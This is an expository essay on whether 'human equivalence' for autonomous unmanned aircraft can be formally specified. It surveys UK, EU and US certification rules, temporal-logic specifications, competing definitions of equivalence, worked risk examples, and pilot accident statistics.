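# Human equivalence as a standard for autonomous unmanned aircraft, and why it is hard to specify formally

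## The demand for human equivalence and what certification requires

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A person on the ground may fly it over a radio link, software may fly it, or the two may share the work. Aviation authorities have set the standard that unmanned aircraft should be at least as safe as aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit. When software does the flying, engineers tend to take this to mean that the software should perform at least as well as the human pilot it replaces, a requirement called human equivalence.

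Human equivalence sounds like a reasonable demand, but it is hard to specify. An engineer can prove that a system meets a requirement only if the requirement is exact, and nobody has stated exactly what a competent pilot does. Aviation managed for a century without such a statement because it approves aircraft and pilots separately.

### One approval for the machine, another for the pilot

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft type meets the requirements for its intended use. Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe the usual process in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014). The manufacturer presents evidence that a new type complies with the regulations. A regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), or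 the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in the United Kingdom, then examines the evidence. If it is good enough, the regulator issues a Type Certificate, and aircraft of that type may use the country's civil airspace.

Under the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (CAP 722, 2024), the highest level of approval covers the certificate as well as the companies that design and build the aircraft, the licensed engineers who maintain it, and the licensed and rated pilots who fly it.

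The requirements for the machine can be exact. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, explain the central one, a paragraph of the European certification rules that engineers call 1309. It requires failures with worse consequences to be rarer. A minor failure must occur less than once in a thousand flight hours, a major one less than once in a hundred thousand, a hazardous one less than once in ten million, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. To show compliance, the designers examine each of the aircraft's functions and ask whether the system might perform it when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it wrongly.

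No such table exists for the pilot. A licence attests that a person has the theoretical knowledge and practical skill to fly a class of aircraft. It does not specify what the holder will decide in a given situation, and the regulator does not ask for a failure rate per decision. Patchett and his co-authors summarise the division as "Safe to Fly – Flown Safely". Certification covers the first half, while the second depends on operating rules and the people who follow them. Patchett and his co-authors write that those rules all assume a pilot who is on board, in control and responsible.

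### What goes missing with the pilot

A manufacturer can get most of an autonomous unmanned aircraft certificated under existing regulations, including the wings, engines and fuel systems. Webster and colleagues point out that the difficulty lies with the functions those regulations leave to the pilot, which the manufacturer must now get certificated too. The regulations for these functions were still largely unwritten when their paper was published.

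The most obvious pilot function to replace is looking out of the window. Pilots have a legal duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft. An unmanned aircraft needs sensors and software to do this instead, a capability called "detect and avoid". The Civil Aviation Authority says it must cover, at a minimum, other aircraft in the air and on the ground, everything else that flies (gliders, balloons, parachutists), terrain and obstacles, and hazardous weather. It must also give the remote pilot some way to judge the weather the aircraft is flying through. A pilot on board does all of this by eye and needs no separate approval for each item.

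Someone also has to understand air traffic controllers' instructions, notice when an engine is running badly, and judge whether to carry on or turn back. The sixth edition of CAP 722, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), acknowledged that all civil standards, past and current, had an "inherent assumption" that a competent human could take direct control within a few seconds at any stage of the flight, and would have enough information to know what was going on.

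A remote pilot only partly replaces a pilot on board. According to Patchett and colleagues, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets worldwide standards, considers a remote pilot to have precisely the same responsibilities as one on board. But a remote pilot sees less and reacts later, and the radio link can fail. When it does, the software has to decide for itself, so even an aircraft with a remote pilot must sometimes act autonomously. The CAA says an automatic function may also have to act in the last seconds before a collision, because the remote pilot's command would arrive too late.

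Patchett and his co-authors doubt that the existing safety analysis can be extended to cover the software's decisions. The analysis deals with functions and their failures, and it barely addresses the choices a pilot used to make, because nobody certifies those choices in crewed aircraft. An engineer can estimate how often a fuel gauge will misread, but even if every component works perfectly, a system can still make the wrong decision about whether to divert because of a suspicious reading. Paragraph 1309 also fits badly because it is meant to keep passengers in the air or land them safely, whereas a sensible design for an empty aircraft might include crashing it somewhere harmless.

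Both Liverpool papers describe the resulting standoff. Manufacturers wanted settled regulations before investing in an autonomous aircraft, and regulators wanted an aircraft to examine before settling the regulations. In the meantime, regulators relied on comparison with what they already knew.

### How the authorities word the comparison

According to Webster and colleagues, the British certification guidelines of the time (which they stress were not regulations) required an unmanned aircraft in civil airspace to be no less safe than a manned aircraft, equivalent to one in its behaviour, and transparent to other airspace users and to existing infrastructure such as air traffic control. "Transparent" means that the others should not have to do anything differently because the aircraft has no one in it.

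These demands are quite different. An aircraft might be very safe yet behave unlike any human pilot, for instance by stopping in mid-air whenever it is unsure. It might also behave just as a pilot would and be equally accident-prone.

The 2015 edition of CAP 722 appeared a year after that paper, so it cannot be the text the researchers were paraphrasing, but it contains the same ideas. Its general policy requires unmanned aircraft to meet "at least the same safety and operational standards as manned aircraft" and to create no greater hazard to people or property than a manned aircraft of equivalent class. This policy compares aircraft with aircraft, but in the chapter on autonomy the Civil Aviation Authority also used the pilot as a standard. An autonomous aircraft would have to obey a controller's instruction, such as to follow another aircraft or confirm that one is in sight, in the same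 way as the pilot of a manned aircraft and within the same time. The decision-making software would also have to handle the same range of exceptional and emergency conditions as manned aircraft do.

The CAA has since revised the document several times, and in June 2026 it still listed version 9.2, of 16 April 2024, as current (Civil Aviation Authority, 2024). This version keeps the core sentence almost word for word but specifies that the same standards apply "when conducting the same type of operation in the same airspace". The authority adds that, with nobody on board, the harm an accident does depends entirely on where it happens, so it concentrates on the risk to third parties and wants more proof where that risk is greater. This moves the comparison further towards outcomes, but the authority still refers to pilot-like performance as well. It defines detect and avoid as a capability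 "at least equivalent" to see and avoid, and says that future autonomous aircraft would operate at least as safely as a system with continuous human involvement.

In both editions, the authority requires unmanned aircraft systems to be deterministic, meaning that the same data must always produce the same response. A human could not meet this requirement, and examiners do not impose it on pilots. Two competent pilots, or the same pilot on different days, may handle the same conflict in different ways that are both correct.

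"Human equivalence" is largely a researchers' label. Patchett and his co-authors come close to defining it when they call replacing the pilot "with technology that can perform in an equivalent manner" the key difference between manned and unmanned flight. Official bodies prefer "equivalent level of safety". The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines this phrase in the summary of its report *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) to mean that an autonomous aircraft may expose people, property and others in the air to no more risk than a crewed aircraft would on the same kind of flight. The commissioners call this a high bar. The comparison changes slightly elsewhere in the summary, where they describe the central problem of autonomous flight as parity of safety with *remotely piloted* operations.

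The two phrases require different things in practice. An operator can reach an equivalent level of safety by keeping the aircraft away from everybody else, and the CAA allows some aircraft with no airworthiness approval to fly on that basis. Nothing in such an aircraft needs to resemble a pilot. When the aircraft has to share airspace with others, the demand for safety starts to turn into a demand for pilot-like conduct, because the other pilots and the controllers expect it.

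### Where the law stands in late 2026

The legal meaning of "autonomous" is narrower than the everyday one. The Law Commission (2024), in its first consultation on the subject, used the definition in Article 2(17) of the UK's drone regulation, 2019/947, under which an autonomous operation is one where an uncrewed aircraft operates without a remote pilot being able to intervene. Someone who watches an aircraft fly itself for six hours without touching a control is therefore still its remote pilot, provided they could have changed its course. The glossary in the 2015 edition of CAP 722 referred instead to flight "without pilot intervention", and on a literal reading those six hours would have been autonomous.

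The Law Commission published its final report on 20 May 2026, after a three-year review for the Department for Transport and the CAA. Its *Aviation autonomy* project page gives the aim as "equivalent levels of safety to crewed flight". Some companies had hoped for a new role of "flight supervisor", a person who oversees many aircraft and steps in only by exception. The Law Commission concluded that such a person is a remote pilot under the present definition and should remain one, because the law needs someone clearly responsible for the flight.

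The rules on certification are less developed. UK law sorts drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories, and allows autonomous operations only in the last two. An aircraft needs certification if it is to carry people, if it measures three metres or more and is designed to fly over crowds, or if it is to carry dangerous goods that call for a high level of robustness. But unmanned aircraft have no certification specifications, which are the detailed technical standards a regulator uses to judge a design. The regulation refers instead to the "applicable" requirements of three sets of rules for conventional aircraft, and nobody has settled which requirements apply. The summary concludes that it is "not possible to certify" an unmanned aircraft for initial airworthiness. CAP 722 states that detailed certification principles for autonomous systems do not exist yet.

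For autonomous flights in the specific category, the operator currently has to allocate the absent remote pilot's duties to somebody. The Law Commission thinks this is hard to do when nobody can intervene, and recommends that the operator should instead have to use an aircraft that can carry out the duties itself. The aircraft would have to keep to its authorised limits, stay out of emergency scenes unless the emergency services permit it, and break off a flight that may endanger people, animals, property or the environment. It would also have to "avoid any risk of collision with any crewed aircraft". That is ordinary legal language for instructing a pilot, and a court would read it sensibly. Taken literally as a design requirement, it is impossible to meet, because two aircraft in the same sky always carry some risk of colliding. Whoever writes the specification has to replace "any risk"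 with a number or a list of situations.

The commissioners think the present framework can cope with simpler uses of artificial intelligence. They expect no approvals of more advanced AI for at least a decade and make no recommendation about it. They also conclude that many rules of the air depend on human judgement or spoken exchanges and do not suit fully autonomous flight. The government must give an interim response within six months of publication, by late November 2026, and a full response within a year.

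New international standards for remotely piloted aircraft should become applicable on 26 November 2026. Amendment 108 to Annex 8 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on which international aviation law is based, covers airworthiness and certification. A new Part IV of Annex 6 covers operation, including detect and avoid. The Law Commission expects the UK to adopt both. They will fill some of the gaps for remotely piloted flight, but the certified category of the UK framework still has no operational requirements for flight in which no remote pilot can intervene.

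The European Union uses the same definition of autonomous operation as the UK, which kept the EU's regulation when it left. The two texts have since diverged, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *List of Revisions* (2026) records further British amendments coming into force in January 2026. In the United States, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 of its regulations in August 2025 to allow routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Under that proposal, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted technical standards instead of obtaining a type certificate, and operators would appoint supervisory staff who would not need a pilot's licence. This approach mostly avoids the comparison with a human pilot instead of resolving it.

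### What a proof would need

Patchett and colleagues note that testing samples only some of the possible behaviours and guarantees nothing about the rest, so test flights cannot prove that an aircraft's software always behaves properly. Their alternative is formal verification, a mathematical analysis of whether the software always meets its requirements. It begins with a formal specification, which states a requirement in a mathematical language so that there is a definite answer to whether a model of the system satisfies it.

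An invented example shows how this works. The rule is: never take off without clearance. Let *takeoff* be true at the moment the aircraft starts its take-off run, and let *cleared* be true for as long as a clearance from the control tower is in force. The rule then reads

□ (takeoff → cleared)

The arrow means "implies". The square is the "always" operator of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. The formula after the square must hold now and at every later point.

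An aircraft that never moves satisfies this formula perfectly, so the engineer will want something more. LTL also has a diamond, ◇, for "eventually", meaning at some point from now on. With it one can write

□ (cleared → ◇ takeoff)

or, in words, every clearance leads sooner or later to a take-off. Any pilot would object. Controllers withdraw clearances, and a pilot who has one will still stay put if there is a van on the runway. The engineer must add exceptions for both, and each exception needs its own basic statement with its own exact meaning. (How close to the runway is the van? Is it moving?)

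Model checking is the most popular way of testing a formula like the first one. A program explores every possible run of a model of the system and reports any that breaks the requirement. Suppose the aircraft's software sets a note when the tower clears it for takeoff, and begins takeoff at some later point if the note is set. The model only has to track whether the aircraft is lined up or rolling, whether the clearance is in force, and whether the note is set. The model checker tries the events in every order and soon finds a case where the tower gives clearance, the software sets the note, the tower cancels, and the software begins takeoff anyway because nothing has erased the note. At that moment *takeoff* is true and *cleared* is false. A month of trials would have missed this error if no controller had happened to cancel. The programmer changes the software so that a cancellation erases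 the note, then runs the check again and finds that the rule holds for every order of events the model allows.

The small model assumes that a cancellation reaches the aircraft at once and that the software understands it. Patchett and his co-authors concede that nobody can model the real world exactly, so engineers prove things about a simplified version and then test whether the simplification was fair. Webster and colleagues checked a software pilot against rules of roughly this kind. They use an additional operator for what the software *believes*, which lets them distinguish between the software having a clearance and believing it has one.

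The demand for human equivalence can also be written as "always, whatever the aircraft does is at least as good as what a competent pilot would do". The square still expresses "always", but a program has no way to look up whether the rest of the sentence is true at any step of a run. The guidance gives no number of seconds for "within the same timeframe" as a pilot, and no list of emergencies for "the same range". It is also unclear which pilot to measure. Highly trained test pilots fly crewed aircraft for certification, and Patchett and his co-authors remark that these pilots may or may not make decisions like the airline pilot at the controls on a particular day.

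The official version, that the aircraft should create no greater hazard than a crewed one, is hard to specify for a different reason. An LTL formula is true or false of each run, but a hazard depends on how often things go wrong over many flights. The comparison therefore needs probabilities, including a figure for crewed aircraft. Engineers distinguish verification, whether they built the system right, from validation, whether they built the right thing. A model checker can verify any property that has been formally specified, but "as good as a pilot" has not yet been specified that way.

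## What "equivalent to a human pilot" can mean

Engineers use "human equivalence" for at least four different requirements. *Certification of a Civil UAS*, by Cameron, Webster and colleagues, uses all four within a few pages: the software that replaces the pilot must keep the aircraft as safe as a manned one, "replicate the functions of the pilot", make decisions consistent with a human pilot's, and follow the Rules of the Air. The paper explains the Civil Aviation Authority's demand for "equivalence" as the ability to comply with existing aviation rules. In their 2014 paper, the same four researchers explained it as equivalence in behaviour.

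### Four definitions

Write H for the human pilot and M for the machine that takes over.

Outcome equivalence means that M's accident rate is no higher than H's. If harm(X) is the harm to expect from a flight with X in charge, the requirement is

harm(M) ≤ harm(H)

It does not matter how M flies, only what comes of it.

Functional equivalence applies to the pilot's tasks one at a time, such as navigating, looking out for traffic, monitoring the engine and talking to controllers. It needs a list of tasks and, for each task t, a scale on which to score a performance:

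score(M, t) ≥ score(H, t) for every task t

AC377, the aviation autonomy committee of the standards organisation ASTM International, favours this approach. Anna Dietrich, a committee member, told Hunt in *Autonomous Flight* that a key concept is whether the system can "meet or exceed the performance of a human pilot", and proposed breaking flying down into skills and tasks. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also works task by task. The agency considers the term "autonomous aircraft" too broad to yield suitable requirements.

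Behavioural equivalence means that M makes the decisions a competent pilot would make. Competent pilots can disagree, so the standard has to be a set of acceptable actions. Let A(i) be the set of actions that a competent pilot might take on information i. Then

action(M, i) ∈ A(i) for all information i

where ∈ means "is one of".

Rule compliance means that M does what the law asks of a pilot. If each rule is a formula φ, the requirement is

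r ⊨ φ for every possible flight r of M and every rule φ

where ⊨ means "satisfies". H has dropped out. The people who wrote the rules had a human in mind, but the check involves only M.

An aircraft can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose its engine is failing and the nearest runway lies on the far side of a prohibited zone. Section 91.3 of the US flight rules, quoted in Standardization News' *Making Autonomous Flight a Reality*, lets the pilot in command deviate from any of those rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. A competent pilot would cross the zone and land on the runway. Software that flies around the zone and comes down in a field has broken no rule, because Section 91.3 permits a deviation without requiring one, but it has not done what a competent pilot would do, and the outcome is worse. The obvious fix is to give the software the same permission,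 but *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, an AC377 white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, leaves open whether the technology is mature enough to judge when to use it.

Blanks et al. also mention that an airline transport pilot must demonstrate a minimum visual acuity, and ask how this translates to a system that does not rely on human sight. A machine that detects other aircraft by radar would fail the eye test but might still have fewer collisions than a human pilot. ASTM (2025) has since published guidance, written by AC377, on how designers can meet the "safety intent" of airworthiness rules that mention a pilot. The intent of the eye test is presumably to ensure that the pilot notices things in time.

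Software might also beat the pilot at every task in separate tests and still crash more often because it hasn't learned, as pilots do, which task to drop. For example, it might deal with a radio call when it should be recovering from a stall. Making the same decisions as a pilot doesn't guarantee the same outcomes either. A machine might turn right for every oncoming aircraft it detects, as a pilot would, but if its camera misses half of them, it will have more collisions.

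*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes five rules for self-driving cars that researchers at the company Mobileye proposed and then expressed mathematically, to give an exact meaning to a driver's duty of "reasonable care". Critics objected that the rules focus on keeping the car from causing accidents rather than on avoiding accidents altogether.

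### Average harm and harm in every situation

Outcome equivalence has two forms, because "no more harm" can refer to the total or to each situation separately. Let s be a situation, meaning everything about a flight that the pilot does not choose, such as the weather, the other traffic and the faults that develop. Let p(s) be its probability. The average form is

Σ p(s) · harm(M, s) ≤ Σ p(s) · harm(H, s)

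where Σ means adding up over all situations. The case-by-case form is

harm(M, s) ≤ harm(H, s) for every situation s

A machine that meets the case-by-case form also meets the average form, however likely each situation is. The reverse is not true, because a machine can make up for doing worse in rare situations by doing better in common ones.

Here is an invented example. Suppose 99% of flights are routine and 1% involve a rare emergency. The human's probability of an accident is 0.000001 on a routine flight and 0.001 in an emergency. The machine's probabilities are 0.0000002 and 0.00105, so it is five times as safe on routine flights and 5% worse in emergencies. Over a million flights, the expected numbers of accidents are:

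| | Flights | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990,000 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Emergency | 10,000 | 10.00 | 10.50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10.99 | 10.70 |

The machine is a little under 3% safer on average, but it fails the case-by-case comparison. If emergencies rise to 2% of flights, the human has 20.98 accidents and the machine 21.20, so the machine fails on average too. The ranking reverses when emergencies make up about 1.6% of flights. The share of emergencies could rise without either pilot becoming better or worse, for example if the operator bought older aircraft or moved to a region with rougher weather.

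So a claim of average equivalence means little without a statement of which flights it covers and how often each kind of situation occurs. Patchett and colleagues are pessimistic about getting this right even for mechanical failures. They write that the situations are too varied to analyze exhaustively and that an estimated failure probability may change over time.

Pilots also influence which emergencies they face. A pilot who declines to take off in fog, or notices a rough engine while still on the ground, avoids the emergency that would have followed. A fair comparison between a human pilot and an autonomous system must therefore begin before the pilot's first decision.

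Flight records would not reliably show a difference as small as the one in the table either. Each pilot would have to make about a billion flights before the expected difference in their number of accidents was twice its statistical error.

The case-by-case form has the advantage of not depending on how common emergencies are. The FAA's framework has a requirement of similar scope. If a pilot has no means to take over a task from the automation, the automation must "reliably identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions". However, this requirement is defined by appropriate behaviour rather than by what a human would have achieved.

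The result of this comparison depends on how finely situations are divided. "Engine failure after take-off" covers many different flights. If s includes every gust of wind, each situation occurs only once, and the machine fails if it does worse than a human would have in even one freak case. No useful machine could pass. A workable compromise is to group situations into classes and compare average harm within each class. The machine in the example would still fail, because emergencies are an obvious class. The failure limits in paragraph 1309 group failures by consequence instead, so they would not reveal that a machine with an acceptable overall accident rate is weak in emergencies.

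A standard of equivalence must also specify which harm to count. Manned aviation has traditionally used the probability that a passenger dies. According to *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), a US National Academies committee report on the FAA's methods, this measure does not suit unmanned aircraft. An aircraft with nobody in it cannot kill its crew, which gives it an advantage over a manned aircraft unless the standard counts only harm to third parties.

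Fleet size also matters. Engineers often ask whether a fleet with a hundred times more aircraft must meet a safety target a hundred times stricter, and the question appears in workshop slides published by NASA. It must if the measure is the number of people hurt each year, but not if the measure is harm per flight.

### Which human, and what "or better" adds

Any formula containing H requires a choice of which human pilot H refers to. In the invented example, suppose an expert has an accident in one emergency in 2,000 and a minimally licensed pilot in one in 500, with the same record on routine flights. The expert would have about six accidents in a million flights, and the minimally licensed pilot about 21. The same machine would fail badly against the expert but pass against the minimally licensed pilot, both on average and in emergencies.

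The average pilot seems the natural choice for comparing accident rates, although averaging over pilots gives a different result from averaging over flights, because some pilots fly much more than others. A practical argument for using the minimally licensed pilot instead is that regulators already let this person fly, so refusing a machine that does just as well seems unfair. The best reply is that weak pilots have different weaknesses and improve with experience, whereas copies of a program share every fault and can all make the same mistake at the same time, for example in fog.

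Comparing the machine with an expert or a rested pilot holds it to a standard that most flights do not meet today. Real pilots are sometimes tired, and a comparison with rested pilots would leave out one of software's main advantages, which is that it does not get tired. On an airliner the machine would replace two people who check each other's work, so comparing it with one of them would be too lenient.

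Some official and industry texts choose a human baseline, usually without discussing the choice. Sogokon and colleagues quote a 2022 FAA document saying that the acceptable risk for unmanned aircraft should be "no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation". General aviation is mostly private and small-scale flying, with a much worse safety record than the airlines. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, summarising AC377's framework, refers to "the available human options", which suggests whoever would otherwise do the job. That seems the right comparison for outcomes, since it measures what would change. But there is no such baseline where nobody would otherwise fly, for example when the alternative to a delivery drone is a van.

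People often ask for performance "as good as a human's, or better". For outcomes, "or better" adds nothing, because the ≤ sign already allows better results. For tasks, it causes no problem as long as performance on each task is measured on a single scale. Detecting traffic needs at least two scales, one for aircraft found and one for false alarms. A more sensitive detector finds more aircraft but also gives more false alarms, so a machine may be better than a human on one scale and worse on the other.

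Adding "or better" undermines a definition based on behaviour. Suppose the machine avoids a collision with a violent last-second manoeuvre that no pilot could judge in time. The manoeuvre is not in A(i), so the machine fails. Anyone who wants to pass it must argue that the manoeuvre was better because nobody died, which relies on the outcome. "Or better" cannot be applied to rule compliance, because a flight either satisfies a rule or breaks it.

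### Comparing two systems when only one has a description

Verification normally tests one system against a stated property, whereas human equivalence is a relation between two systems. Computer scientists can verify some relations of this kind. For example, they can prove that a new version of a program always gives the same output as the old one, without stating what the right output is. But these proofs rely on the code of both programs, and there is no such code for a human pilot.

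Costello (2020), a doctoral thesis on naval aviation, calls the qualification of military pilots "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who designates a pilot as fully qualified trusts that person to make good decisions when something goes wrong. The officer may have excellent grounds for this trust, but it does not give engineers a measurable standard to compare an autonomous aircraft with.

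Cameron and colleagues planned to fill the gap by observing and mapping what a human pilot does before, during and after a particular flight, developing software to match, and showing that it behaves as a human pilot is expected to. Their case study was a flight from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland. They called a successful match "a step towards" demonstrating human equivalence. Even this plan was too large for the project, so they limited themselves to a proof of concept on parts of the software that senses and avoids other aircraft.

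Even a complete map would have covered only one flight. An engineer could build a model of the pilot from many such maps and prove that the machine is equivalent to the model, but the proof would not show that the model is equivalent to the pilot.

### The argument that the standard cannot be formally specified

These difficulties form an argument with five premises. If all five are true, nobody can currently write human equivalence as a formal specification, but there is a serious objection to each premise.

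A formal specification must, by definition, have a definite answer for any model of the system, but it can still involve probabilities. Sogokon and colleagues note that aviation safety standards are often probabilistic. A statement such as "the probability of a collision is below one in ten million per flight hour" is definite, and engineers can write it in a logic that deals with probability.

A formal comparison with a human requires a formal description of the human, but for average outcomes that description can be a single number. If accident records show that human pilots cause an average harm of c per flight, the requirement becomes harm(M) ≤ c, which is a property of the machine alone. This works as long as the machine's flights resemble the flights used to calculate c. A single number is not enough for behavioural equivalence, which needs the whole set A(i), or for the case-by-case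 form, which needs a separate figure for every situation.

Nobody has a formal description of what a competent pilot can do. Some regulatory requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill level can do, and Sogokon and colleagues write that these are "not presently amenable to formalisation". The best reply is that this may change, since researchers can measure how pilots perform and examiners already turn competence into pass marks. An engineer can also replace a vague standard with an exact one, as the Mobileye researchers did with "reasonable care", and prove that the system meets the replacement. This is progress because people can more easily dispute whether a standard captures what they wanted once it is written down, but the replacement is not yet a specification of the original standard.

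*Nobody can list all the situations, or say how likely each one is.* Engineers can instead state their assumptions about the environment and prove that the system behaves properly whenever those assumptions hold, which Sogokon and colleagues describe as a contract. But pilots are especially valuable when the assumptions fail. The FAA credits them with resilience, meaning that they manage failures and conditions that neither the designer nor the operator anticipated. It adds that once a task is autonomous, it becomes difficult or impossible for a pilot to provide this resilience. A contract therefore covers only part of what the pilot did, and the designer needs something else for the rest, such as a monitor that detects when an assumption has failed.

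Many would deny that regulators need to compare unmanned aircraft with a human pilot. The National Academies define safety in aviation as keeping the possibility of harm at or below an acceptable level of risk, without mentioning a pilot. Patchett and colleagues likewise describe acceptable safety as a risk that society is willing to take. The National Academies suggest asking whether unmanned aircraft can be as safe as other background risks of daily life. They remark that nobody grounds aeroplanes because birds fly in the same airspace, although birds can bring them down.

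This is the most damaging reply to the argument. The acceptable level still has to be based on something, often the record of human pilots, as in the text about general aviation. But a committee makes that comparison once, when it chooses the number, and the engineer who has to prove that the aircraft meets it doesn't need to consider human pilots.

A better objection is that a limit on harm is not enough to make aircraft behave predictably, as they must in shared airspace. That takes rules, and many existing rules leave it to the pilot to judge exactly what they require.

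The argument is therefore sound for behavioural equivalence, at least for now, and for case-by-case comparison of outcomes. It fails for average outcomes, where the hard parts are choosing a target number and finding enough evidence that the aircraft meets it.

### Accepting new risks when the total falls

AC377 has taken the idea of average outcomes further. ASTM's *New Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes the committee's first report, from 2019, as a framework for considering risks and safety benefits together in the context of an operation. In Vertical's summary, an imperfect automated function may be worth accepting, provided it increases safety overall. The committee's later white paper, by Blanks and colleagues, recommends developing a "net risk assessment framework", which would count the risks that automation removes as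 well as those it introduces.

The National Academies had put the principle more bluntly in 2018, recommending that the FAA allow unmanned operations that reduce the total safety risk to society, "even if they introduce new aviation safety risks". That total includes benefits outside aviation. For example, if a drone inspects a mobile phone mast, nobody has to climb it, so the avoided risk of a fall counts in the drone's favour.

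In the invented example, the machine prevents about 0.8 accidents per million flights in routine flying and adds 0.5 in emergencies. On the net-risk view it should fly, because refusing it means accepting more accidents. The National Academies complain that the FAA treats the status quo as safe and asks for ever more data about anything new, while limiting the flights that would produce the data. They also point out that an uncertain risk is not necessarily a high one.

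The first objection to adding up the risks is that the total hides who bears them. The climber who no longer has to go up the mast is safer, while the person underneath the drone loses a little safety and gets nothing in return. The National Academies observe that the public tolerates much higher risks for people who fly in small private aircraft than for people on the ground, probably because most of the public never flies in one. Even the National Academies do not rely on the total alone. They want the FAA to set acceptable levels of risk that include the risk to people on the ground and the risk of collision with manned aircraft.

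Rare events also contribute most to the total in the example, and they are the hardest to estimate. The National Academies concede that collecting enough data on very unlikely risks may be difficult, and suggest combining limited data with simulations. A modest error in the frequency of emergencies is enough to reverse the ranking of human and machine. A calculation of net risk also favours the machine because it leaves out events that nobody has foreseen, and so omits the benefit of having a pilot to handle them.

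Net risk is also hard to write into a specification because it depends on the operation as well as the aircraft. The same drone with the same software might pass when it inspects a mast, because it saves a person from having to climb, and fail when it films a wedding, where it removes no such risk. Engineers therefore cannot prove that a drone meets a net-risk standard by examining its software, although a regulator can still use the standard to decide whether to allow an operation.

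The opposite policy has drawbacks too. In 2018 the United States did not allow true autonomy for commercial drones. According to the National Academies, this was because nobody could guarantee that a learning system would respond safely in every conceivable situation. No human pilot could give that guarantee either, and the National Academies thought the policy was causing aviation to miss opportunities to become safer.

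A reasonable compromise would require total harm to fall and also limit the harm in each class of situation and to each group of people. The limits would have to let the machine do slightly worse than a human in some cases, or the compromise would be the same as the case-by-case form.

AC377 is not yet working on specific standards, according to Aerospace America's *Aviation standards group to address automation-centric design paradigm*, but it plans to publish a paper on automation within a year of its October 2026 symposium. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) gives methods for analysing how to divide functions between a pilot and the aircraft. It assumes that a human pilot remains in command, and ASTM states that the methods are not a means of complying with any specific regulation.

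## How well human pilots perform, and what the records leave out

A requirement that an unmanned aircraft do no more harm on average than a human pilot needs a figure for the average harm human pilots do. Safety bodies publish accident rates every year, but the rates differ by a factor of a hundred between fleets, and none separates the pilot's contribution from the aircraft's.

### Accident rates depend on the fleet

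The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil accidents in the United States and keeps the official statistics on them. As of April 2026, the newest tables in its *Statistical Reviews* go up to 2024. The board treats larger passenger and cargo airliners as one group, smaller commuter and charter aircraft as another, and everything else as general aviation.

The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives preliminary 2024 rates of 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation and zero for the major airlines. Zero is useless as a standard because nobody could ever show that a machine meets it, but a longer period gives a usable rate. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), US airlines had 0.006 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours between 2001 and 2017, or one for every 16.3 million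 hours. General aviation's 2024 rate is more than a hundred times that.

The gap between airlines and general aviation is smaller for all accidents, most of which are not fatal. Airlines had 0.181 accidents per 100,000 hours over the same period. General aviation had 3.86 in 2023, about twenty times the airline rate, and 0.65 of those were fatal. General Aviation News (2025) reports the general aviation figures from the annual review by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

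Software that had one fatal accident in a million hours would be about six times as safe as the general aviation fleet and sixteen times as dangerous as the airlines, so whether it passes depends on which fleet it is compared with. The 2022 FAA document that tied acceptable risk to general aviation used the more lenient comparison. Commercial helicopters may be a fairer comparison for drones that spray crops or carry loads. AOPA reports that they had 0.55 fatal accidents and 2.66 accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours in 2022, but the fatal rate is based on only eight accidents.

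The standard also changes over time. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) shows that the fatal accident rate fell from 0.95 in fiscal 2019 to an estimated 0.68 in fiscal 2024. As of late August, the estimate for fiscal 2026 was 0.52, according to General Aviation News' *General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (2026). An autonomous aircraft that matched the 2019 rate would have nearly twice the rate estimated for human pilots in 2026.

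Worldwide airline accident figures differ by publisher. For 2025, the airlines' trade body IATA counted 51 accidents, or 1.32 per million flights, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. ICAO's rate for the same year was 2.2 per million departures, according to Goytia's (2026) *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025*, and the Flight Safety Foundation counted 101 accidents to airliners of all types (AIN, 2026). Figures for past years can also change. IATA (2025) put the 2024 rate at 1.13, but a year later gave it as 1.42. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* warns that a single year may not reflect the long-term trend, and uses a ten-year moving average instead. A specification that cites "the human accident rate" must therefore name the publisher, the fleet, the years and the edition.

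### Why an accident rate for crewed aircraft is not a rate for pilots

Crewed aircraft crash because of engines, weather, maintenance and air traffic control as well as pilots. Several of these often contribute to the same accident, which makes the pilot's share hard to isolate. Investigators implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents. Multiplying the fatal accident rate of 0.65 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.52 for pilots, but that figure may include accidents that also had other causes. Such calculations have become easier since May 2026, when the NTSB (2026) added causal and contributing factors to its public accident dashboard.

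The answer would still be the wrong target for software. An accident in which the pilot mishandled an engine failure involves both pilot and engine, and "human error" can include the errors of mechanics and controllers. More importantly, the accidents attributed to mechanical faults are only those the pilot failed to prevent. Software flying the same aircraft has the same engines and flies in the same weather, and it must also handle the failures that the pilot used to catch.

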